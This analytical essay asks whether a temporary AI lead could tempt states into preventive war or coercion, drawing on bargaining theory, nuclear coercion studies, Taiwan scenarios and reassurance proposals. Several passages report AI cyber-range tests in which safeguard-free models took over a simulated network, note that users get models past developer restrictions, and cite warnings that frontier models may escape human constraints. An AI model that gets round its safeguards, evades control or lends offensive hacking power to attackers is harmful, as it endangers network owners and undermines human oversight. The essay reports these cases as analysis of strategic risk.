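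His forecast was close. Japan conquered most of what it wanted in about five months, then lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942. By the end of the war, American shipyards had completed seventeen large carriers of a single class. Japan had used a temporary advantage to seize territory, but it could not hold that territory once the advantage ended, because its enemy had an economy more than five times as large and no longer wanted to compromise.

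Japan attacked the United States in 1941, whereas the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1948, despite being stronger relative to its rival than Japan had been. Japan's leaders thought peace would ruin them, while Americans could expect to be rich and fairly secure even after the Soviet Union had the bomb. A state that leads in AI by a few months and expects to return to rough equality is closer to the American position. It would be closer to Japan's if it thought its rival would catch up and then pull far ahead.

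### Whether states use their windows

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera presented a general theory that covers cases like Japan's. A window of opportunity is a period when a state has an advantage that it expects to lose. A window of vulnerability is a period when it is, or expects to be, unusually exposed to a rival. In 1941, Japan had a window of opportunity and expected a window of vulnerability to follow.

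Van Evera argues that large, fast shifts in power lead declining states to attack and also make war more likely in other ways. A state that is running out of time takes more risks in a crisis and hurries its diplomacy, so it may abandon talks that could have succeeded. The commitment problem also makes agreements less valuable to it, and its rising rival has a reason to hide its real demands until it has grown stronger.

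In a 1984 article, Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack while they have a temporary military advantage, and found that they usually do not. In 1905, for example, Russia had lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have done little to help its ally France. Germany provoked a crisis over Morocco that year but did not go to war until 1914, when France and Russia were both stronger. Lebow thought that leaders' political needs and fears explained such decisions better than military opportunity did.

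Van Evera and Lebow can both be right, because the share of wars that begin in a window of opportunity is different from the share of windows that end in war. Suppose 100 states have such a window, five of them attack, and three other wars break out for unrelated reasons. Windows then precede five of the eight wars, which makes them look dangerous, but 95 of the 100 close peacefully.

Lebow's finding suggests that any one short AI lead carries a low chance of war, but the risk would add up if the lead changed hands often.

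### Why a short lead makes for weak threats

Coercion takes time because the leading state has to make its demand, convince the target that it is serious, and wait while the target debates, consults allies and asks for clarification. A target that expects to catch up soon has every reason to draw this out as long as possible.

Suppose a leading state has seven months of its lead left and can harm its rival by 5 units a month until the lead ends. Refusing a demand could bring the rival up to 35 units of harm, so it should give in if doing so would bring only 30. But if it can draw out talks for two months without suffering any harm, refusing would bring only 25, and it should refuse. The leading state could start the punishment on the day it makes its demand, but then it has less time to find out whether the threat alone would have worked, and the rival has a reason to hit back.

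The coercer may also struggle to find a demand that is both valuable and likely to be accepted. In the same example, suppose a tariff cut makes the rival lose 1 unit a month. It would lose only 7 in total if it can restore the tariff when the lead ends, so it would agree, but the coercer would gain little. A permanent concession that made the rival lose 100 would be worth much more to the coercer, but the rival would rather endure the loss of 35.

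A demand that a rival stop training its largest AI model is weak because the rival could stop at once and start again as soon as it had caught up by other means. A demand to dismantle data centres would be harder to reverse, but the rival would resist it more strongly and could spend months arguing about inspection. Napoleon III had similar trouble when he tried to use a brief lead in ironclads to extract British support.

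Coercion with a short lead works best when the target can quickly hand over what is demanded and can't easily take it back. In September 1938 Germany was ahead of Britain and France in rearmament, but they were starting to catch up. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, and German troops had occupied it within about ten days of the Munich agreement. The region contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications, so the country could no longer defend itself, and Germany took over the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. The concession itself shifted the balance of power, as ceding the mountain pass does in Powell's theory.

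A state can avoid the target's stalling by taking what it wants. The political scientist Dan Altman (2017) counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which states seized territory without their opponent's consent, compared with 13 in which a public threat made the opponent hand it over. These counts suggest that a state in a hurry may be more inclined to seize territory than to demand it, though they don't measure how often each method succeeds.

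### What nuclear superiority has gained

The best evidence on whether a large technical advantage helps a state coerce others comes from nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about what it shows. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected about 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without serious fighting. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats from other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they still found that nuclear weapons did not make threats more likely to succeed.

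They argue this is because nuclear weapons can punish an opponent but are poorly suited to seizing what it holds. An army can seize a disputed province if its owner refuses to give it up, while a nuclear attack would destroy the province or do the attacker enormous political damage. The target therefore doubts a nuclear threat unless the attacker's own survival is at stake.

Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied only crises between nuclear powers, 20 of them from 1945 to 2001. He divided each crisis into pairs of opponents and recorded whether each state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals, which gave him 52 observations. The states with more warheads succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those with fewer. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down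 first.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 52 observations from 20 nuclear crises, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | The nuclear state with more warheads and the one with fewer |
| Measure of success | The target meets the demands without serious fighting | The state achieves its basic goals in the crisis |
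| Success rates | 20 percent with, 32 percent without | 54 percent with more, 15 percent with fewer |

Each side has found weaknesses in the other's work. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that Kroenig's observations are not independent, because he counts each pair of states twice and some crises appear in several pairs. A state can also achieve its goals by keeping what it already had, which is deterrence rather than coercion. Kroenig can answer that most of the threats in the larger collection were made against non-nuclear states, so they show little about superiority between two nuclear powers. Weak states may also give in to a nuclear power before it makes any threat, which would leave mostly the hard cases in the data.

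The two results are compatible, since nuclear weapons might add little to most demands and still help the stronger side in a dangerous crisis. But Kroenig's evidence is too thin to support a policy of coercion. When the United States had the larger arsenal, it often also had the stronger navy, air force and economy, which could also explain its successes. In the Cuban crisis, for example, it had overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean. Even on Kroenig's figures, the superior side failed to achieve its goals nearly half the time. Neither study separates advantages that were about to end from lasting ones, and the stalling problem suggests that temporary ones work less well.

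### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

An AI lead would be much more useful in a crisis if it could remove the target's ability to retaliate, through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either.

Arithmetic shows how reliable a disarming strike would have to be. Suppose the target has 100 nuclear weapons that can reach the attacker, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

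| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Fearon also considers whether AGI might hack and disable the computers and communications that control a country's nuclear weapons. He thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could isolate its nuclear control systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders with printed codes that only the sender and receiver have. It could also choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, because no intelligence could predict the result without seeing the coin.

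Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could put missile submarines in lakes, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of generals, but he thinks anyone facing one would have worse problems than nuclear strategy.

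He concludes that even a state with AGI could not safely coerce a nuclear power over anything vital, because the target could raise the risk of nuclear war or even use a few nuclear weapons.

The best argument against Fearon is that many of his countermeasures, such as new submarines or hidden weapons, would take years. The defender could not finish them during a seven-month lead, so it would depend largely on the forces it already had. Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike more likely to succeed if those forces stayed the same. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than the United States, and only some of them could reach American cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

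The arithmetic above also assumes that each weapon survives or fails separately. A cyberattack on a shared command system could disable many at once, so the attacker might not need thousands of independent successes. If one such attack had a 90 percent chance of stopping all retaliation for long enough, the odds would be far better than the 0.6 percent in the first row of the table. A government that thought war was coming anyway might settle for reducing the damage.

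Fearon still seems right about a deliberate attack. A 10 percent chance of full retaliation is a terrible gamble for a state whose alternative is rough equality in seven months, and the attacker would have little time and no way to test the 90 percent figure beforehand. But the opposing case matters a good deal once a crisis has begun. Fearon himself thinks the more likely danger is that each side fears the other will strike first. In the same collection, Miles Brundage worries that a state might feel forced to strike if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

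### Hacking that a state could use at once

Cyber capability is the clearest example of AI power that needs no factories. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models passed a much harder test, which AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

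Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, and this one had none. The models began with a connection to the network but no passwords. They had to gain administrative control of the research computers, and AISI gave them that goal and no other guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, give the results:

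| Model | Runs it solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also makes clear. The network had automatic protection on each computer, but no security staff or AI watching for intruders and responding to them. One important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 or later. Zorz adds that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems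 without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the company Irregular, points to similar limits. The model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI's result suggests that a well-designed network is no longer enough protection by itself. It doesn't show that the same models could get into a power grid or a military command system with alert defenders. But a state would run the models without safeguards, and it could add human experts and a much larger budget.

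Cost would hardly limit such a state. At the median price in the test, 10,000 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1.7 million. If only 1 percent succeeded against real networks, the attacker would break into 100 of them. With enough computing power, it could make all the attempts within days. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

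Such a capability would be better suited to a surprise attack than to a threat. To make a threat believable, the leading state would have to show what it could do, perhaps by briefly shutting down a port or a telephone network. The target's engineers would then look for the weakness the attacker had used and close it. Unlike a tank division, a secret way into a computer system usually becomes less useful once the enemy has seen it. A state with many separate ways in could reveal one and still use the rest, but it would have to persuade the target that it had others.

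The target can also improve its defences before it catches up in AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates in the months after a June 2026 warning from Western intelligence agencies, and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by September. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker can accept a tool that fails or causes damage half the time, but a hospital can't let such an unreliable AI rebuild its network.

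Hidden access might be a state's most lasting gain from a few months' lead in hacking. An intruder can create new accounts or plant code that continues to work after the owner has fixed the original weakness. The leading state could do this in thousands of systems and keep the access for a later crisis. Once the rival had equally good AI, it would probably find some of this access, but it could not be sure that it had found all of it. That uncertainty could make the rival more cautious, or lead it to mistake an ordinary failure of an important system for an attack.

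### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most obvious thing China and the United States might fight over while one of them leads in AI. China claims the island and has not ruled out force, while the United States arms it and has not made clear whether it would fight to defend it. The effect of a lead therefore depends on which country has it.

If the United States were ahead, it would mostly want to keep things as they are, so it could use its lead for deterrence and would have little to seize. China would have good reason to wait for the lead to end. Taiwan would be protected until then, but the danger would return afterwards. Washington might use the time to strengthen Taiwan's defences with mines, missiles and drones, which would remain useful after China had caught up. China could then conclude that its chances of taking Taiwan were shrinking and act sooner, as Japan did after the American naval programme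 of 1940.

A Chinese lead would be more dangerous because China wants to change the status quo. A short advantage is also well suited to seizing territory, since an army that has taken an island can defend it after losing its technical superiority. Fearon is sceptical of most claims about AGI and war, but he writes in Kreps and colleagues that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If one side could also find every hostile intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other's sensors and communications, its conventional forces might become much stronger for a time.

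He also gives reasons for doubt. An invading force has to cross open water, where better surveillance and targeting would expose it to fire, so the technology would probably favour the defender once both sides had it. Cyberattacks could also make commanders on both sides less confident that any complicated operation would work, which might discourage either side from starting one if they were equally good at cyberattacks.

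Time is a further obstacle for China. An invasion would require hundreds of ships and large stocks of fuel and ammunition, and the United States would probably notice the preparations. If China began them only after taking a seven-month lead in AI, much of the lead could be gone before the first landing. China could start a blockade sooner, but coercion works only if Taiwan gives in, and Taiwan could hold out while the United States caught up. The lead would matter most if China had already prepared an invasion for other reasons and was waiting for a favourable moment.

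## What governments can know about a lead, and how they might reassure each other

A government has to decide whether to fight before it knows how long a lead will last. Suppose a state is behind, would lose little from war (0.05 in the earlier example), and thinks conversion is impossible. It would wait out a seven-month lead but strike to avoid a twelve-month one. If the lead will last seven months but its analysts expect twelve, it will start a war because their forecast is wrong.

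The same error has the opposite effect on the leading state. If that state had a 90 percent chance of winning and would lose 0.32 by fighting, it would attack if it expected its lead to last another seven months but hold back if it expected another 24. A belief that the American lead will last for years could therefore make Washington more patient and Beijing less patient.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know what is coming. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly expect a state with a temporary AI lead to be unsure how large the lead is and how long it will last, and so to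 have less reason to attempt anything drastic. Their point is stronger for the state ahead, which can wait at less risk. A state that is behind may fear that by the time it is sure, it will be too late to act.

### Secret projects

Fearon's and Powell's basic models take a shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts happen because a government chose to invest in military strength. If a rival can see every such investment, its threat to attack deters them and there is no war. But a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

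An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the shift, the losses from war and the quality of intelligence interact. A state could use 2 units of benefit to build a secret project that would transfer 20 units of future benefit to it from a rival. A preventive war would end the project, and the builder would lose 20 units and the rival 5.

If the project would transfer only 4 units, the rival would not fight a war costing 5 to stop it, even with proof. The builder would go ahead in peace. At 20 units the rival would fight if it found the project, so the builder's decision depends on s, the chance of discovery. Building in secret pays if

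20 × (1 − s) − 20 × s > 2

which is true when s is below 45 percent. With better intelligence than that, the builder leaves the project alone and the rival has no reason to attack.

With worse intelligence, the rival can no longer assume there is no project just because its spies have found none. It prefers to attack once it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above 25 percent (5/20). An attack at that threshold would hit a state with no project three times out of four. If the rival lost only 2 by going to war, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, and nine in ten attacks at that threshold would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. Their main case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

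AI fits this model only partly. A government can decide not to build a bomb, but no government of a large economy can decide against developing AI, and companies would carry on for commercial reasons. The threat of attack can't deter a shift that nobody in government chose. It could deter a specific step, such as a state project to automate AI research, if the rival could see that step. MAIM also depends on rivals being able to see such steps.

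How much a rival can see depends on the source of the lead. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains that a few companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide. Foreign governments can therefore estimate how much computing power a country has. They have more trouble finding out what it is being used for and who controls it, since a company may rent machines in another country. Better training methods leave no visible trace. A lead that compounds through better research could therefore stay hidden much longer than one built on extra chips.

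### Telling a fading lead from a growing one

Even accurate intelligence may not settle whether a lead is fading, because a shrinking lead and a growing one look alike at first. In the earlier illustration, an 8-point gap between two states' models shrank by about 10 percent a month when copying outweighed feedback and grew by about 5 percent a month when it did not. Suppose a rival's analysts know that one of these is happening, but their measurements are typically off by 2 points, a modest error given how much the measured American lead moves with each new release. The last column gives the chance that analysts relying on a single measurement would mistake a shrinking lead for a growing one, or the reverse.

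| Months later | Gap if the lead is fading | Gap if it is growing | Chance of a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 38% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 20% |
| 6 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 5% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 0.1% |

Analysts would estimate a lead more accurately if they combined several measurements, but some errors would not average out, such as those caused by unreleased models or by benchmarks that one side has prepared for. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

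One misleading measurement could lead a government to strike. A government that starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the lead is growing, and measures a gap of 10 points after three months, should raise its estimate to about 45 percent. If it thought a growing lead meant permanent defeat, and the war cost was 0.20, that estimate would exceed the 36 percent at which it would strike over a seven-month lead. A fading lead would produce a reading that high only about one time in fifty, but the government would take many readings over a long rivalry.

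Governments also have no agreed threshold for alarm. In its exercises on a Chinese breakthrough, RAND found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers with the same intelligence report could recommend different policies because one had a stricter definition of AGI.

### Ambiguity or speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks this murky period is the main danger. Her chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. She argues that governments could count missiles, but AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United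 States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than approaching it slowly. Her argument assumes a moderate amount of openness, such as published test results and visible data on the scale of training. She also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes. For example, a government could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or which reply would likely lead to escalation. If rivals built their own simulations to shared technical standards, their forecasts might converge.

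Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies under pressure to release first spend less time on safety. He reports that outside experts often get only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. He expects armed forces to face the same pressure, which could lead to a "flash war" (named after the 2010 stock market flash crash), in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, and he doubts there will be that much time with AI.

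Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timetables. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 was much closer to his forecast. Her argument that a shorter wait is safer could still hold, but faster progress leaves less time to arrange the openness it requires.

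Whether a faster transition is safer depends on how much speed raises the monthly risk of war. Suppose a slow transition takes 60 months with a 0.1 percent chance of war in each, or about 6 percent in total. If a faster transition takes 30 months and raises the monthly risk to 0.15 percent, the total falls to about 4 percent. If the monthly risk triples to 0.3 percent, the total rises to about 9 percent. Powell's condition gives some reason to expect the larger increase, because fast shifts may not allow a deal at each step as slow ones do.

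Openness would help however fast states race, and Kreps has the stronger case on this point. But a close race gives each side a reason to hide its progress. Kreps acknowledges that this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may end up worse off. She hopes that states will disclose their progress in small, verifiable steps. Unless they do, racing faster would shorten the period of ambiguity but also make each month of it more dangerous.

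### What leaders seem to believe

Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that peace depends less on the pace of AI and its actual effects than on what decision-makers believe about them. Enthusiasts have said that AGI could give its owner unstoppable weapons, near-perfect defences, explosive economic growth and the means to manipulate rival political systems. A government that expected its rival to gain even one of these might attack, even if the rival would never have gained it. Mueller does not think this is likely, because a frightened government must also conclude that force will help, and leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly when they go to war.

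American leaders talk as if they were in a race that somebody can win. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That describes an open-ended competition for market share and adoption more than a race to AGI. Mazarr finds that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. Anyone in Beijing who fears a permanent American advantage could read the plan and these assumptions as evidence for that fear.

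Company leaders make stronger claims, such as Amodei's remark that a temporary lead might become durable. Mueller notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because doing so attracts investment. Chinese officials may not take this incentive into account. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power.

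Several things suggest that Beijing is not racing to AGI. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think open-weight models could benefit China in the long term by making the rest of the world dependent on Chinese AI, even if American models are better. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and sets no date for AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

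An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, suggests that views in Beijing may be changing. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", published in November 2026, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. One essay does not show what Xi Jinping believes. But Rendall and colleagues thought politicians might dismiss the idea as science fiction, and the essay makes that harder to assume.

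The essay could raise or lower the danger of war. If Chinese leaders mainly fear that people will lose control of AI, they share that fear with many Americans and have something to negotiate about. But if they come to expect an intelligence explosion controlled by the United States, they may think permanent defeat is more likely.

Games give a little evidence about how such beliefs affect decisions. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies. Teams whose governments seem to be falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers have become more worried about this over time. But because the game is about transformative AI, its players accept the prospect of such AI from the start, while real leaders may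 still doubt it.

Mueller advises whoever is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies at war adapt to each other, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories, and that AGI would face many of the obstacles that now make decisive victory between great powers so rare. A government could use these arguments to reassure rivals, and leaders who accepted them would have less reason for secrecy, haste or preventive attack. The advice is sound if the lead is transient, but if the lead were compounding, this reassurance would be false, and a rival that discovered this would have less reason to believe later reassurances.

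### Making an attack fail or cost too much

A state can discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, by making it more harmful to the attacker, or by making peace more attractive. Mueller calls these approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

In the earlier example, the first two approaches work even against a rival that expects to lose everything, but they have to be much stronger. The next table assumes a seven-month lead and gives the cost at which the trailing state would stop wanting to attack. The last column assumes defences that let only one attack in five prevent the lead.

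| Believed chance of permanent defeat | Cost needed if the attack always works | Cost needed if it works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 36% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When the lead is sure to end, almost any loss from attacking is enough to deter the state that is behind. When that state is certain of permanent defeat, the loss must be about fifteen times as large to deter it, with or without defences. The threat of nuclear war could be enough to deter an open attack in every row of the table, but not necessarily a cyberattack that the state could try with almost no loss to itself.

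Protection includes hardening data centres, spreading them out, keeping spare capacity and intercepting attacks. The data centres' owner has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also lists concealment. Hiding data centres makes them harder to hit but gives a rival less evidence that the state isn't building something dangerous. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro, that could push the chance of discovery below the 45 percent at which peace held. The "preempt" half of Mueller's label means attacking the rival's means of attack first, which could itself start the war.

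Threats of retaliation have to be believable to deter an attack. Mueller thinks large missile strikes are relatively easy to deter, since the victim would know who had launched them. Hidden cyberattacks are harder to deter, because an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not work either, since a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI to destroy a more valuable one. Better ways of tracing attacks would help, and Mueller sees no obvious drawback to them, because they don't threaten anyone who does not attack.

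Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader strategy for the United States, called AGI Rideout, that relies on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

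Rideout reduces the fear of being caught in a weak position. A country confident that it could get through a rival's seven-month lead has less reason to attack before that lead begins. The rival also has less reason to attack during the lead, because it is less likely to win.

An American Rideout strategy would do little to calm China if the United States were ahead. China would need resilience of its own, and by this logic the United States should welcome some of it. Patell and Guest recall a precedent, in that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. But building up such defences could look like preparation for an attack, and few American politicians would want to justify helping China protect itself.

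If the lead compounds, most of these defences will work only for a while. A country could patch its networks against AI six months better than its own, but not indefinitely against AI whose lead keeps growing. Nuclear retaliation is the main exception, because a state can retaliate without being its rival's equal. If Fearon is right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind would remain hard to conquer even if it became poorer and weaker in every other way.

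Mazarr proposes a similar approach, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would also formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other AI-related disasters. His plan depends on AI progress being gradual, as he expects, and he accepts that a single decisive threshold would change matters. "Staying even" would also be impossible for a state facing a compounding lead.

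### Promising restraint

Reassurance directly addresses the fear that the leading state will use its power. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could promise restraint, starting with the hardest case, in which a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They think it would be hard to make a credible promise then, but a real rival would be unsure whether such power was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether the United States would use it.

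If a Chinese analyst gave each of these three doubts a 60 percent chance, multiplying them would put the danger at about 22 percent. That exceeds the 14 percent threshold for striking over a seven-month lead when the war cost is 0.10. If American actions halved only the last estimate, to 30 percent, the danger would fall to about 11 percent and China would wait, even if it was not convinced that the United States was harmless.

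Words alone are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would say the same things. A signal is more convincing if it costs something, but the cost has to fall on the right action. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

- Tying hands: the state pays only if it breaks the promise, for instance through damage to its reputation.
- Sunk costs: it pays now, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs: it pays later, whatever it does.
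- Reducible costs: it pays now and gets some or all of the money back if it keeps the promise.

Sunk and installment costs are poor ways to reassure rivals here. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain more from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful government would, so it would accept the same costs and break its promise later. Reducible costs are more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word.

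The deposit would have to be worth more to an aggressive government than exploiting its lead. A deposit of 30 would be enough if exploiting a seven-month lead were worth 20, but too small if a compounding lead raised that value to 500. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

Intentions can change too. They call this the type shift problem. A government may make a sincere promise today but become more aggressive once dominance is within reach, or lose the next election to a more aggressive opponent. This is less of a problem for a seven-month lead, which may well begin and end under one president, than for a compounding lead, which would outlast every official who had made the promise.

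Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make domination impossible, rather than just less attractive. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and train the model to refuse requests that would violate it. Special hardware could keep AI from gaining the most threatening abilities. These guarantees face large obstacles. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply undo much of its training. The proposed hardware might take several years to develop, far longer than any lead so far. And an AI without dangerous abilities might still contribute to research that produced dangerous weapons.

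Such a guarantee would be least reliable for a compounding lead, because the leader's AI would be designing its successors. Each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Patell and Guest add that the guarantee might be unwise even if it worked, because an AI that nobody could retrain might also preserve its developers' mistakes.

China would also struggle to reassure the United States, because it could break any promise about what it would do after catching up. If the American lead compounded, China would never catch up, so the United States would not need that reassurance. However, the reassurance that the United States could offer China would be inadequate.

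### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for talks about AI. President Biden and President Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks can help even without a treaty. Patell and Guest think sustained contact gives each side some evidence about what the other wants, even though both know that diplomats choose their words strategically. Regular meetings also partly address the type shift problem, because they show whether intentions are changing. Washington could learn from them whether Beijing believed its assurances, which it might otherwise discover only when China attacked. Talks would also establish a working channel before a crisis. Brundage points out that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban crisis had shown they needed one.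 He warns that even a hotline might be too slow for a flash war.

The easiest subjects are dangers that both countries would face. Brundage suggests keeping people in control of AI, stopping terrorists from using it to make biological weapons, and protecting the most capable models from theft by smaller states and criminals. Root found that conditions for cooperation could arise in a model of the race when it included shared risks such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people in the Chinese system would recognise such risks.

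Agreeing on the length of a lead would be harder. The state ahead might understate its lead to avoid alarming its rival, or overstate it to discourage competition, and the rival would know this. Inspection is also difficult, Vaynman and Volpe explain, because the same AI models may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspection thorough enough to verify a limit could therefore expose valuable secrets, whereas inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different, for instance through distinct hardware. That could reassure governments about particular weapons, though it would not show how quickly a company's research was accelerating.

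More modest steps could still help each side learn more about the other. Brundage proposes that countries give notice of major model releases and capability upgrades, let their safety researchers work together, and arrange visits to research sites. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro, raising the chance of discovery from 30 to 50 percent would make the secret project not worth pursuing, so even imperfect intelligence could prevent a war.

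Better information could reassure a rival if the lead is temporary, but if the lead compounds, the same information would remove the doubt that had kept the rival from attacking. Negotiators would then have to address the growth itself, perhaps through a verified limit on automated AI research or by giving the rival a share of the leader's computing power. The leader would have to concede more than it would for a temporary lead, and the two sides would have to agree before the weaker one fell too far behind to bargain.
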